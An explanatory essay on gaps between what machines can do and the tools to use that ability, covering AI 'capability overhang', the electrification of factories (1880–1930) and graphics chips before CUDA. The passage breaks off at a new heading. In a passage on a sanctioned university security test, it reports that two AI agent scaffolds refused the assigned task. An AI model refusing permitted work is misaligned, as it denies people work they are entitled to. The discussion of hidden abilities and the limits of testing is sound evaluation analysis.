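# How long capabilities wait for the tools to use them, and what this implies for AI

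## What a gap between capability and tooling is, and how its length is measured

A gap between capability and tooling is a period when a machine could do something useful but people lack the software, equipment or working methods to make it do so. Economic historians have studied such periods in the spread of electric power and computers. AI researchers now disagree about how much of a gap there is for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

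In 1997 Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer, beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. *Measuring hardware overhang*, an analysis of progress in chess software, found that the present-day program Stockfish plays at Deep Blue's level on a 486 personal computer from 1994. So a desktop machine older than the match could have played as well as Deep Blue if anyone had known how to write the program. The analysis puts the gain from better software at about a hundredfold in computing power, or ten years.

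A *capability* is what people can make a machine or model do with the best tools and methods, whether those exist now or come later. *Tooling* is the software, equipment, interfaces and working methods that let people use a capability. A *latent capability* is one that no existing tool or method lets people use. For example, the 486 processor had a latent capability for champion-level chess in 1994.

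*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines a capability as the targets a system can reach within a given budget of work and a given size of input. The budget is necessary because, without one, even a very slow computer can solve any puzzle with a finite number of answers by trying them all.

### Four dates

The length of a gap depends on where the clock starts and where it stops. Four dates serve as markers:

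- demonstration: someone first shows that the machine can do the task;
- usable tool: a tool arrives that non-specialists can use;
- common use: use reaches half of its potential;
- measured effect: researchers first detect a result in the world, such as higher output per worker.

In a hypothetical example, an inventor demonstrates a workshop device in year 0, and in year 5 a firm sells a version that an ordinary mechanic can run. By year 22, half of the workshops that could use it do. Economists find its effect in the productivity figures in year 40.

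| From | To | Length of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Usable tool | 5 years |
| Usable tool | Common use | 17 years |
| Demonstration | Common use | 22 years |
| Usable tool | Measured effect | 35 years |
| Demonstration | Measured effect | 40 years |

All five figures are correct for the same device. The *tooling gap* is the 5 years from demonstration to usable tool. An *adoption lag* is the time between an invention and its use in a given country, firm or industry, whatever the cause of the delay. Here it is 22 years, if "use" means common use. Two technologies can be compared only if their delays are measured between the same kinds of events. Factory electrification took decades to affect productivity, but that figure isn't comparable to the few years between an AI model and its first popular product.

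Each date also depends on what the researcher decides to count. "Half of potential use" requires an estimate of the potential. If a device suits 600 of 1,000 workshops, common use arrives with the 300th buyer. A researcher who counts all 1,000 as potential users has to wait for the 500th, who may buy ten years later or never. The date of measured effect depends on when someone collects figures that show the effect, which can be years after it begins. For a young technology, the later dates may not have arrived yet, so only a minimum gap can be given. If no effect has been measured six years after the demonstration, the gap is at least six years.

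These measurements leave out the time before a capability is demonstrated. The 486 could have played champion-level chess from the day it left the factory, but the measured gap begins only when somebody demonstrates it. A capability that is still latent has no demonstration date, so people can work out how long it waited only in hindsight.

### Four causes of delay

A long delay can come from a missing tool, cost, the need to reorganise, or a task that cannot benefit from the capability. People often fail to distinguish these causes, which leave different evidence.

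Without the right tool, even enthusiastic, well-funded specialists fail at the task or manage it only with great effort. Soon after a tool appears, use rises on the same machines and at about the same price.

When a capability is too expensive or out of reach for most people, those who can pay or who live in the right country already use it, with the same tools that everyone else would use. A sign of this is that use spreads as the price falls or access widens, while the tool stays the same. One commenter on the online essay *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* gave an example from AI. Spending vast amounts of computation on each answer might give today's models the abilities of models 6 to 12 months away, but at a cost that would make this "somewhat impractical".

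If buyers own a tool and can afford to run it, but only those who have changed their layouts, jobs or habits gain from it, the delay is probably due to the need to reorganise. The test is to compare two owners of the same tool, only one of whom has rearranged work around it. New firms should also gain earlier than old ones, because they have little to rearrange.

Finally, the task may not benefit at all, in which case there was no latent capability for it and nothing was delayed. The evidence for this has to come from people who have the tool, can pay for it and have reorganised, yet still do no better than people without it. Low use alone is not enough. A better tool might still change the result, so the case grows stronger as successive tools leave it unchanged.

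The effect of a new tool is hard to isolate because other things usually change at the same time. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, added a chat window to a kind of model that OpenAI had offered to programmers since 2020. But OpenAI had also improved the model in the meantime, and it let anyone try the new product free. The rush of users that followed therefore doesn't show how much each change contributed.

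Survey data have the same weakness. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) reports large differences between countries in how intensively people use ChatGPT. The possible reasons it lists cover all four causes, and include affordability, internet connections, digital skills, complementary tools and the mix of industries. More usefully, it also reports that among active users of ChatGPT's paid version for businesses, 19% had never used data analysis and 14% had never used the reasoning feature. The tool existed and someone had already paid for it, so the two main explanations left are that these people had not learned to work with it or that it was of little use to them.

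OpenAI, which sells the product, tends to attribute the gap to users needing to learn the product and use it more deeply. The technology analyst Benedict Evans, whom Willison (2026) quotes, suspects that talk of a "capability gap" avoids admitting that the product doesn't clearly fit what customers want. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* likewise objects that AI may not yet be ready for use everywhere. The usage figures don't show which explanation is right. Researchers could test this by training some of the idle users, changing their workflows, and comparing their results with those of similar users left alone.

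### Language models in brief

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Its *weights* are the internal numbers that training determines. Two systems with the same weights use the same model, even if they are different products.

Training starts with *pre-training*, in which the model learns to predict enormous quantities of text. The result is a *base model*, which continues a passage fluently but has not yet been trained further to follow instructions. All later training is called *post-training*. It includes *fine-tuning* on selected examples and *reinforcement learning*, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. Post-training changes the weights, often at little expense. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed a range of improvements to finished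 models and found that fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

Other improvements don't change the weights. A *prompt* is the text that a user or a program gives the model, and including a few solved examples can improve the answer. A *scaffold*, or harness, is software around the model that gives it tools and memory and lets it work in repeated steps. For example, it might let the model run code, read the error message and try again. *Elicitation* means using prompts, tools, scaffolds or further training to get the best performance a model is capable of.

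When a model is trained further, it becomes harder to tell which capabilities it already had. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described an early example in his newsletter, *Import AI 321* (March 2023). Stanford researchers bought about $500 worth of sample answers from a commercial OpenAI model and spent about $100 fine-tuning LLaMA, a model from Facebook, to produce Alpaca. In a blind comparison with the OpenAI model, Alpaca won 90 times and lost 89. Clark suspected that Alpaca did well because it had learned to imitate a far more expensive model. If so, part of its skill may have come from the sample answers, and the fine-tuning did more than uncover what LLaMA could already do.

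### Why a failed test does not show that an ability is absent

Write $P(m)$ for how well a model performs a task with method $m$, where a method is some combination of prompt, tools and scaffold that stays within a fixed budget. The model's capability is the best result over all such methods:

$$C = \max_m P(m)$$

Testers can try only some methods, so their best result is a lower bound on the capability $C$. Even if that result is poor, $C$ may be high, because it is the maximum over all methods, including those nobody has invented.

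*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) reaches a similar asymmetry through philosophical work on human abilities. It argues that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". A model that fails a test may therefore be unable to do the task, or the test may not have got it to try.

Clark (2025), in *Import AI 438*, reports a security experiment that shows how easily poor tooling can be mistaken for a lack of capability. Researchers set AI agents and ten human professionals to look for weaknesses in a university network of about 8,000 machines. Three existing scaffolds found nothing. Two refused the task, and the third stalled early because its plan of work was too rigid. The researchers had also built a scaffold for the task, ARTEMIS, in which a supervisor directs any number of sub-agents. It performed at the level of the professionals.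 Someone who had tested only the other three scaffolds might have concluded that AI systems could not do this work.

Failures can also have more mundane causes. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists random variation in the output, ambiguous wording, and software that misreads a correct answer. It recommends judging a model by stable patterns across groups of similar questions, never by a single question.

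Successes also need checking, because they can come from luck or human help. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) rules out lucky hits by counting a capability as present only if the average score, over many questions and prompts, stays well above a baseline and survives small changes of wording. The paper calls a capability "latent" if prompting or steering can draw it out and "absent" if the model needs training to acquire it, so its "latent" includes abilities that existing methods already reach. *From Grind to Grasp* separates what a system has stored from the assistance it receives at the time, and a prompt that spells out half the solution is assistance. In the debate over the overhang essay, one sceptic complained that many elicitation techniques rely on this kind of human labour, which reduces the AI's share of the work.

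*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that gaps in testing create uncertainty, but "they do not prove that a dangerous hidden capability exists". One commenter defending the overhang essay came close to treating uncertainty as evidence of hidden capability. When a sceptic asked for examples, the commenter replied that in three years people will know much more about what to do with models, even if the sceptic cannot think of an example now. That may well be true, but it doesn't indicate how much more the models could do. One critic suggested a rough bound, which is to look at how well a model does on tasks its developers have trained it on heavily and assume that with better elicitation it could do as well on messier work. Another asked whether the best models of 6, 12 or 18 months ago could match today's if they had every current method of elicitation. This can be measured if someone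 has kept the old weights, but results from old models only suggest what the newest ones may be able to do.

### "Hardware overhang" and "capability overhang"

An *overhang* is unused capability or computing power that people could quickly put to use once they had something that is missing. The older term is "hardware overhang". AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines it as a situation in which enough computers to run many powerful AI systems already exist by the time someone develops the software. People would then soon be running a great many copies of the first such system, a prospect raised in arguments about pausing AI development. The related entry *Computing Overhang* emphasizes better algorithms and cites a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms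 for the remaining 43,000.

In a "capability overhang", the software exists as well. The model has finished training, but people don't know what it can do. Clark, who popularised this use, applied the phrase to language models in November 2022 in *Import AI 310* (Clark, 2022), after reading a list of 137 abilities that had appeared abruptly as models grew. People knew of those abilities only because somebody had built a test for each, and Clark asked about the ones that nobody had thought to test for. The best-known passage followed in March 2023, in the same issue that described Alpaca. Clark wrote that GPT-4, "like GPT-3 before it", had a capability overhang because neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the full extent of what they had released.

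By January 2026 the phrase had taken on another sense. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had heard it repeatedly at the World Economic Forum in Davos, where it meant the gap between what AI can do and the value organisations get from it. OpenAI's report defines the overhang as the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them. It measures this gap among subscribers to one paid plan, where a user at the 95th percentile uses seven times as much of the model's reasoning as the median user. This gap is much closer to an adoption lag than to a latent capability, because the heavy users have already found the capability and put it to work.

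## Historical records: electric power in factories, 1880 to 1930

An electric motor probably first drove factory machinery in 1883, the year after Thomas Edison began selling electric power. American manufacturing productivity began to rise sharply in the 1920s. This gap of roughly 40 years is the best-known example of a long delay between a technology's first use and its economic benefits. In *Computer and Dynamo*, the economic historian Paul David used it to help explain why computers had so far done little for productivity (a dynamo is an electric generator). He urged economists to allow for a long transition whose course depends on earlier choices. Electricity is a *general-purpose technology*, one that many industries use and that brings its full benefits only with further inventions and reorganisation.

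Factories may have delayed switching to electric power because they lacked the right equipment, because electricity was expensive or unavailable, or because they had working steam engines and no reason to rebuild. Newer data on counties and individual mills help distinguish between these explanations.

### How power reached the machines

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes four ways of getting power to machines, which overlapped for decades. Under the oldest, direct drive, a water wheel or steam engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts connected these *line shafts* to shorter countershafts, and more belts ran down to the machines. The machines therefore had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts and belts turned all day, even if only a few machines were working, and one broken shaft could stop a whole room.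 By various estimates, turning the shafts took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power.

Before 1885 electric motors usually produced less than one horsepower. Frank Sprague, a former Edison employee, then introduced reliable larger motors, and about 250 of them were running in American cities by late 1886. Factory owners at first used motors to replace steam engines. In *electric line-shaft drive*, a motor turned the existing shafts and everything else stayed in place. At the Ponemah textile mill in Connecticut, a single motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms, which let the mill draw power from a dam upriver without changing the factory floor. This made sense for owners who already had shafts and knew the problems with them. One shoe factory in Maine kept such a system until 1962.

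In 1891 the engineer H. C. Spaulding argued that the long shafts were the problem and proposed *group drive*, in which each group of machines has its own motor and a short line shaft. General Electric ran its works in Schenectady, New York, this way, with 43 motors. Managers could stop one group while the others kept working, and point the short shafts in any direction. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory with six wings at right angles to the main building, which would have been very awkward with a single long shaft. However, the machines in a group still had to line up along a shaft, and they worked best if they ran at similar speeds under a steady load, so managers had to arrange them by power needs as well as by the order of the work.

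*Unit drive* gives every machine its own motor, so a machine can stand almost anywhere a wire can reach. Owners could arrange machines in the order the material passed through them, and move one without disturbing the rest. With no shafts to hold up, buildings could be lighter, and there was room overhead for skylights and travelling cranes. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, credit unit drive with making possible single-storey factories in which material moved in a line without doubling back. Group drive offered some of these benefits, and Ford's Highland Park plant, the home of the assembly line, used both kinds of drive. But machines that shared a shaft had to stay together, so only unit drive let owners base the layout entirely on the flow of materials.

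Owners gained little from the energy savings. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but Devine puts fuel or purchased electricity at 0.5 to 3% of production costs, so this saved less than 1% of the total. The larger gains came from output. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers who often got 20 or 30% more output from the same floor space, machinery and workers. The Government Printing Office fitted 40 more presses into its existing building. These reports came from early adopters who were pleased with the results, so they probably overstate what an average factory would have gained.

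Unit drive also needed far more motor capacity than group drive. Suppose ten machines each draw up to 5 horsepower, but never more than 8 in total. One 8-horsepower motor can drive the group, while unit drive takes ten 5-horsepower motors, or 50 horsepower. In practice the ratio was often between five and seven to one. For this reason, most engineers in the 1890s advised against unit drive for all but the largest machines.

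### Forty years by the four dates

The demonstration dates from about 1883. When a usable tool arrived depends on the capability. For an owner who only wanted to replace a steam engine, Sprague's motors of 1885 and 1886 were enough, at least in a small workshop. Unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor, also needed machines that could take a motor, and in 1901 manufacturers still generally built machine tools for belts and pulleys. By 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted 30% of their models. That year the engineer F. B. Duncan said there would be no lasting progress "until the motor and the tool are designed for each other". A 1928 textbook still described built-in motors as a trend.

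A shop that wanted unit drive also had to choose between two kinds of motor. Direct-current motors could run at different speeds but were expensive and needed attention. Alternating-current motors, on sale from 1892, were cheaper and simpler but ran efficiently at only one speed. Utilities increasingly supplied alternating current after 1895, so these motors could also use the cheaper power. The trade-off mattered less in the following decade as factories bought more specialised machines that needed only a narrow range of speeds. Devine could not tell whether the motors caused this specialisation or resulted from it.

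Common use is easier to date. Electric motors made up less than 5% of the capacity for driving machinery in 1899 and 53% in 1919. If their share rose steadily between the 1909 and 1919 censuses, it reached half in about 1918. If only 80% of capacity was ever worth electrifying, motors reached half of that potential in about 1914. These figures include motors that turned old line shafts, and nobody counted unit drive separately. Devine infers from engineers' debates, machine design and the supply of power that unit drive became the main form of electric drive only after the First World War. In 1926, a General Electric engineer still thought group drive was better for some factories.

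Devine reports the economist John Kendrick's productivity indexes, which measure output per hour worked and output per unit of capital (buildings, equipment and inventories).

| Year | Electric share of mechanical drive | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1879 | none | 100 | 100 |
| 1889 | very small | 126.8 | 77.5 |
| 1899 | under 5% | 146.2 | 69.9 |
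| 1909 | 25% | 166.5 | 59.4 |
| 1919 | 53% | 186.6 | 48.9 |
| 1929 | 78% | 321.5 | 74.5 |

Between 1899 and 1919, electric motors went from being rare to providing over half of mechanical drive in factories, yet output per hour rose no faster than before. From 1919 to 1929, output per hour rose by 72%, compared with 12% in the previous ten years, and output per unit of capital, which had halved since 1879, rose by 52%. In these national figures, the measured effect came in the 1920s, about 40 years after the demonstration.

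### Why the surge came in the 1920s

David and Wright measure the surge by *total factor productivity*, which is output relative to labour and capital combined. Its growth is what remains of output growth after subtracting the growth of those inputs:

$$\frac{\Delta A}{A} = \frac{\Delta Y}{Y} - \alpha\frac{\Delta K}{K} - (1-\alpha)\frac{\Delta L}{L}$$

Here $A$ is total factor productivity, $Y$ output, $K$ capital, $L$ labour and $\alpha$ the share of income that goes to capital. For example, if output grows by 5%, capital by 2% and labour by 1%, and $\alpha$ is a quarter, total factor productivity grows by 3.75%.

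In American manufacturing this measure grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups. The exception, transportation equipment, had already done unusually well in the previous decade. David and Wright argue that such a broad change needs a cause at work almost everywhere, and they see electrification and a change in the labour market as the two main candidates.

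Their explanation of the delay starts with the steam factories that already existed. Suppose a steam factory costs $10 per unit of output to run, an electric one costs $7, and constructing either adds $4 per unit. Someone building a new factory would choose electricity, at $11 per unit instead of $14. An owner who already has a steam factory would keep it, because running it costs $10 per unit and replacing it with an electric one would cost $11. Many owners were therefore right to wait until their old factory wore out or demand justified a new one. Those who did buy motors often added them to existing equipment, which limited their gains.

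Power from utilities also became cheap late. Rates fell substantially in real terms only after 1914 to 1917, as companies built large central plants and connected them across whole regions. They first needed political change to free them from regulation by individual towns. According to Devine, factories generated the electricity for 64% of their motor capacity in 1909, but by 1919 they bought the electricity for 57% of it.

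The investment boom of the 1920s then let firms build new factories around unit drive. These factories saved capital as well as labour, because the buildings were lighter and material moved through them faster. Capital per unit of output had risen in all 17 major industry groups between 1899 and 1909, but in the 1920s it fell in 15 of them. David and Wright found that electrification was linked to the rise in output per unit of capital, and that this link strengthened over the decade.

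The labour market changed at the same time. More than a million Europeans a year had come to the United States in the decade before 1914, but the war and then new laws ended mass immigration. After 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier. Employers hired more carefully and their workers stayed longer. Higher wages alone could have raised output per hour, even without unit drive, by pushing firms to replace workers with machines. David and Wright reply that this alone should lower output per unit of capital. But in the 1920s the industries where labour productivity grew fastest also tended to be those where capital productivity grew fastest. They conclude that electrification and the new labour market reinforced each other.

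This account is plausible, but cheap power, new factories and high wages all arrived within a few years of each other. It is therefore hard to tell from national and industry figures what would have happened if one of them had come 20 years earlier. Places where one of them did come early can help answer that question.

### Early gains near cheap power

*Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) used hydroelectric plants for this purpose. Hydropower was much cheaper than most other electricity, but early on nobody could send it far at a reasonable cost. Electricity prices and usage suggest that the advantage ended about 70 kilometres from a plant. Even in 1947, electricity further away cost about one cent more per kilowatt-hour, a difference of roughly half the average price.

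They assembled census figures for 142 industries in 134 mostly urban areas, at ten-year intervals from 1890 to 1940. A plain comparison of counties near and far from dams would be misleading, because a river valley may have other advantages. So they also compared industries that had used a lot of power per unit of output in 1890, such as flour milling, with industries that had used little. Cheap electricity should help the power-hungry industries most. Their equation is

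$$\Delta \log y_{ict} = \gamma_t\,(HP_i \times Prox_c) + \theta_{it} + \theta_{ct} + \varepsilon_{ict}$$

where $y$ is output per worker and the change runs from 1890 to year $t$. $HP_i$ is the power intensity of industry $i$ in 1890, and $Prox_c$ is 1 if county $c$ has a hydroelectric plant within 70 kilometres and 0 otherwise. The two $\theta$ terms remove whatever affected an industry everywhere or a county as a whole, and $\varepsilon$ is the unexplained remainder. That leaves $\gamma_t$, the extra gain of power-hungry industries near a dam. Suppose flour mills near dams gain 12 percentage points more than clothing makers there, while far from dams they gain only 5 points more. The estimated effect is then 7 points.

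Being near a power plant raised labour productivity more in industries that used power more intensively. By 1900, the gain was about 4% larger for an industry at the 75th percentile of power intensity than for one at the 25th. This difference grew to about 11% by 1920 and stayed there until 1940. It did not exist in 1880, before factories had electric motors.

Fiszbein and colleagues then repeated the analysis without comparing counties, looking only at differences between power-intensive and other industries nationwide. The gains appeared only in 1930, consistent with the older literature. They argue that electricity brought gains quickly wherever it was cheap, but too few factories had cheap power to affect the national figures noticeably. They conclude that the main barrier was price or lack of supply, rather than the need to reorganise factories.

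In 1893 a textile mill in Columbia, South Carolina, needed power from a river, but the bank was too steep for a mechanical drive. General Electric offered alternating-current motors, reportedly at least six times as powerful as any it had built before, and the mill was running on them in 1894. The mill had cheap power and a strong reason to use it, and it got the missing equipment in about a year. By 1895 a tenth of American manufacturing patents already mentioned electricity.

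The evidence for the 4% gain in 1900 is much weaker than the evidence for gains by 1920. Motors made up less than 5% of mechanical drive nationally in 1899, so the early gain must have come from a few heavy users or from something else about those places that favoured power-intensive industries. The main measure also relies on a 1912 map of plants, some of which may not have existed in 1900. When Fiszbein and colleagues used only plants that existed in 1900, their estimates became much noisier, though they still found gains by 1920.

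A larger problem is that the method cannot detect anything that raised productivity equally in all counties, because the $\theta$ terms remove it. The productivity surge of the 1920s was this kind of broad change. The advantage of being near a dam stayed at about 11% while national output per hour rose by 72%. Fiszbein and colleagues therefore give good reason to think that electricity raised productivity early where it was cheap, but they do not show that the early gains were as large as those from the new factories of the 1920s.

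Dating the effect of electricity by productivity alone would also put it decades too late for small firms. In places and industries with large firms, cheap power raised output per worker at once. Where firms were small, output and employment both grew, and output per worker didn't change significantly until 1940.

### Old plant and reorganisation

*Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) follows individual factories, which isn't possible with the census figures because the original records for this period no longer exist. Damron used factory reports published by North Carolina's labour department to build a panel of 714 cotton mills, with 5,426 yearly records between 1905 and 1926. The share of mills using electricity rose from 5% to 83% over the period.

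Electrified mills produced 13% more per worker than the others, but better-run mills may have been quicker to electrify. Damron therefore measured how each mill's productivity changed after it electrified, compared with mills that did not electrify at the same time. Labour productivity rose by about 10% and total factor productivity by about 9%. Extra machinery and power explained little of this, and the mills did not run more night shifts or switch to more valuable goods. Damron concludes that they must have rearranged their machines, although the reports do not describe layouts or distinguish group from unit drive.

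Mills that ran entirely on electricity produced about 11% more per worker than mills without it, while mills that combined electricity with steam or water produced only about 1% more, a difference that could be due to chance. This fits David and Wright's claim that old equipment held back the gains from new motors. But the comparison is between different mills, and the best-run ones may have been the most likely to convert completely.

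The pattern of adoption is stronger evidence that old investment slowed electrification. Steam-powered mills were about eight percentage points more likely than water-powered ones to electrify by the next report. Water power cost little once the wheel was in place, so water-powered mills had less to gain. Larger mills also switched sooner, probably because they could spread the fixed cost over more output. A mill's earlier productivity made no detectable difference. After 1915, new mills overwhelmingly started with electricity, while many older mills kept steam or water. By 1929, cotton mills bought 77% of their power as electricity in North Carolina, where the industry was young, and 41% in Massachusetts, where the mills were older.

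Of 136 mills that entered after 1919, 19 had no electricity. Three of these had bought an existing factory, and five were in towns where no mill had electricity. Access to electricity mattered in other industries too. Factories within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to be electric than those more than 70 kilometres away, but Damron found no advantage for those between 30 and 70 kilometres away. The national study found an effect at greater distances, perhaps because it measured from the centre of each county. Factories owned by corporations were also more likely to have electricity than those owned by individuals, mainly because corporations had more capital.

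Reorganisation seems to have contributed to the gains without being very slow in itself. Fiszbein and colleagues found that, within about ten years of electricity's arrival, industries near dams that used a lot of power had more capital per worker, a smaller share of craftsmen and a wider range of occupations. Utilities also helped customers with the change. In 1905 Detroit Edison offered to lend manufacturers motors and to do the engineering and installation free of charge. Such a service was easier to sell to firms putting up new buildings than to firms that already generated their own electricity.

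### Electricity's share of the surge

Even if this explains when factories electrified, electricity may account for only part of the surge. Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017) estimated electricity's share in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*. They divided the American private economy into 38 industries and corrected for the rising education of workers, which earlier studies had partly counted as productivity growth.

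The estimate of electricity's contribution to growth in the 1920s has two parts. The first is the progress of the electrical industries themselves, at about 0.07 percentage points a year. The second is the benefit to the factories that used electricity, beyond what they paid for it. This was estimated by testing whether productivity growth sped up more in manufacturing industries where the horsepower of electric motors per hour of labour grew faster. It did in the 1920s but not detectably in the 1930s, and the effect was smaller than David had suggested. The benefit to factories in the 1920s came to 0.16 points a year. Together, the two parts make up about 0.23 points of total growth of 1.63% a year, or 14%.

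That is a share of growth in the whole private economy, about three quarters of which came from manufacturing. Damron cites estimates that electricity accounts for between a quarter and a half of productivity growth within manufacturing from 1919 to 1929. The 0.16 points are only about an eighth of that manufacturing growth. The estimates differ a lot because there is no agreed way to measure such spillovers. Motor horsepower is a fairly good guide to unit drive, which needs several times as much of it, but it misses layout improvements made without new motors. It may also pick up other changes in firms that were investing heavily.

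Bakker and colleagues give more credit to education, research and strong competition, which pushed American firms to scrap old methods. Even by the highest of these estimates, electricity accounts for only half of manufacturing's growth, so the size of the surge is a poor measure of what factories had lost by waiting. The 1920s are still a reasonable date for when electricity's effect became visible nationally.

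### How much of the delay was a tooling gap

The obstacles overlapped, so their lengths do not add up to 40 years.

| Obstacle | When it mattered most | Kind of delay |
|---|---|---|
| No reliable motor above one horsepower | 1883 to 1885 | Tooling gap |
| Few machines built to take their own motor | 1890s to about 1904, for some machines into the 1920s | Tooling gap |
| Electricity expensive or unavailable | 1880s to about 1917, longer in remote places | Cost and access |
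| Steam and water plant that still worked | Until the owner rebuilt, often in the 1920s | Sunk investment |

The tooling gap lasted about two years for the simple task of replacing a small steam engine. It was probably around ten years for unit drive, from the first users in the 1890s to the adapted lathes of 1904, and longer for machines that needed a complete redesign. Better machines in 1895 would have helped printers, and factories near Niagara Falls, where power was cheap. Most other manufacturers would still have waited for an affordable supply, and those with good steam engines would have waited longer. Cost, access and sunk investment therefore explain most of the 40-year delay.

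Long-distance transmission is the hardest obstacle to classify. For factory owners it was a problem of access, since competitors near dams were already using the same motors, but utilities needed equipment and methods that engineers had not yet developed. Fiszbein and colleagues think the limits of transmission gave some places an advantage until the 1950s. If power lines count as tooling, the tooling gap was 30 years or more.

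## Technical records: graphics chips before CUDA, 1999 to 2012

A graphics chip, or GPU (graphics processing unit), calculates the colour of every pixel on a screen. A game needs millions of these colours many times a second, and most of them don't depend on one another, so designers fill the chip with simple arithmetic units that work in parallel. A computer's main processor, or CPU, has to run every kind of program, including ones in which each step needs the result of the step before, so its designers use much of the chip to run such sequences quickly.

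By 2006 graphics cards made for computer games were some of the cheapest hardware for fast arithmetic. *A Survey of General-Purpose Computation on Graphics Hardware* (Owens, Luebke and colleagues, 2007) reported a measured speed of 240 billion operations a second for a card from ATI, compared with a theoretical maximum of 25.6 billion for a fast dual-core Intel processor. The card was tested on one favourable operation, a multiplication followed by an addition, repeated many times, so most real programs would have run much more slowly. A similar card from ATI's rival NVIDIA cost $378. Graphics chips were also improving faster, by a factor of 1.7 to 2.3 a year compared with about 1.4 for processors.

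Anyone could buy these cards, so price and access explain little of the delay, though they held back factory electricity for decades. The cards were hard to use because programmers had to present every calculation to the chip as a picture to draw. CUDA, which NVIDIA released in 2007, let them write in a version of C, a common programming language. The chips themselves also changed in those years, so they are not a clean example of a delay caused only by missing tools.

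### A calculation disguised as a drawing

A game describes a scene as triangles. The graphics chip works out where the corners of each triangle fall on the screen, finds the pixels inside it, and computes a colour for each pixel. Early chips could do this only in ways the manufacturer had fixed in the hardware. In 1999 NVIDIA gave programmers a limited choice of ways to combine colours. ATI's Radeon 9700, released in 2002, did its pixel calculations in floating-point numbers, the format that scientific programs use for fractions and for very large or small values. By then programmers could write a short program, called a *pixel shader*, that the chip ran once for every pixel.

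Göddeke, in *GPGPU::Basic Math Tutorial*, shows how to use such a program for a simple piece of algebra. The task is to update a long list of numbers $y$ using another list $x$ and a constant $\alpha$:

$$y_i \leftarrow y_i + \alpha x_i$$

On a CPU this takes a loop of two lines. On a graphics chip the programmer had to do the following:

1. Store both lists as *textures*, the images that games wrap around objects. Each pixel holds four numbers, for red, green, blue and transparency, so a list of 1,048,576 numbers fits in a texture of 512 by 512 pixels.
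2. Write a pixel program that reads the matching pixel from each texture, does the multiplication and addition, and returns the answer as a "colour".
3. Redirect the output from the screen to an image in memory, because the screen keeps only eight bits per colour and cuts off values outside a fixed range.
4. Draw a rectangle of 512 by 512 pixels, which makes the chip run the program once for each pixel.
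5. Read the finished image back as numbers, or use it as a texture in another round of drawing.

A pixel program could read from anywhere in a texture but write only to its own pixel. It also couldn't read and write the same texture, so the new $y$ had to go in a third texture. If a program contained a choice between two calculations, the chip often did both and threw away one result. Complicated tasks took dozens of rounds of drawing, known as *passes*.

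Göddeke's shortest program for sending 16 numbers to a card and reading them back, without calculating anything, is about 50 lines long. Cards accepted different texture formats, and no single version of the code ran on every card in the tutorial. According to Owens and colleagues, a scientific program often required experts in computer graphics and experts in the scientific problem to work together.

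### A neural network in about twenty pixel programs

Researchers at Microsoft who worked on handwriting recognition had a good reason to put up with this, because training a recogniser could take three weeks or more. A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and passes on a result, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. In *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms* (2005), Steinkraus, Buck and Simard described a two-layer network they had trained on a graphics card to recognise handwritten digits. They had rejected decision trees, nearest-neighbour search and several other methods because these methods read memory too often.

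Data moved slowly between the processor and the card, especially from the card back to the processor. The weights therefore stayed on the card throughout training, and only the images were sent over, in groups of 1,000. Even so, the network needed at least 300 units in its middle layer before the faster arithmetic made up for the time spent moving data.

The most awkward step was the one that networks use most, the *inner product*:

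$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i$$

A CPU computes this in a loop that keeps a running total. Pixel programs can't keep one, because the program for one pixel can't read a neighbour's result from the same pass. Steinkraus and colleagues used the first pass to multiply the weights by the inputs and later passes to add up the products. For example, with eight inputs and passes that add numbers in pairs, the first pass gives eight products, and the next three passes reduce them to four sums, then two, then one. The real program did somewhat better, because the chip could combine the four numbers in a pixel in one step. The whole training procedure took about twenty pixel programs, and the card ran all of them for every image.

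They compared an NVIDIA card with their own fairly basic processor code and with Intel's Math Kernel Library, a set of routines Intel had tuned for its processors.

| Units in the middle layer | Basic code, training images per second | Speedup from Intel's library | Speedup from the NVIDIA card |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 500 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 600 | 165 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 89 | 2.2 | 3.3 |

The card trained the largest network 3.3 times as fast as the basic processor code. Intel's library, running on the same processor, was 2.2 times as fast as the basic code, mainly because it moved the weights through the processor's fast memory more efficiently. The card was therefore 1.5 times as fast as good processor code (3.3 / 2.2). For the smallest network, the library was much faster than the card.

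An ATI card was faster still, at up to seven times the speed of the basic code, but networks trained on it made about twice as many errors. The card stored the digits of each number in only 16 bits. Training depends on many tiny changes to the weights, and at that precision adding 0.000005 to a weight of 1 leaves it at exactly 1. The card was accurate enough to run a finished network, and ran it 3.4 times as fast as the basic code, compared with 1.1 times for Intel's library.

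Both cards ran well below their advertised speeds, probably partly because neither manufacturer had published enough about its chip's fast memory for outsiders to tune their code as Intel had tuned its library. But someone who could double training speed by using Intel's library had little reason to write twenty pixel programs for another 50%.

### What Brook and CUDA removed

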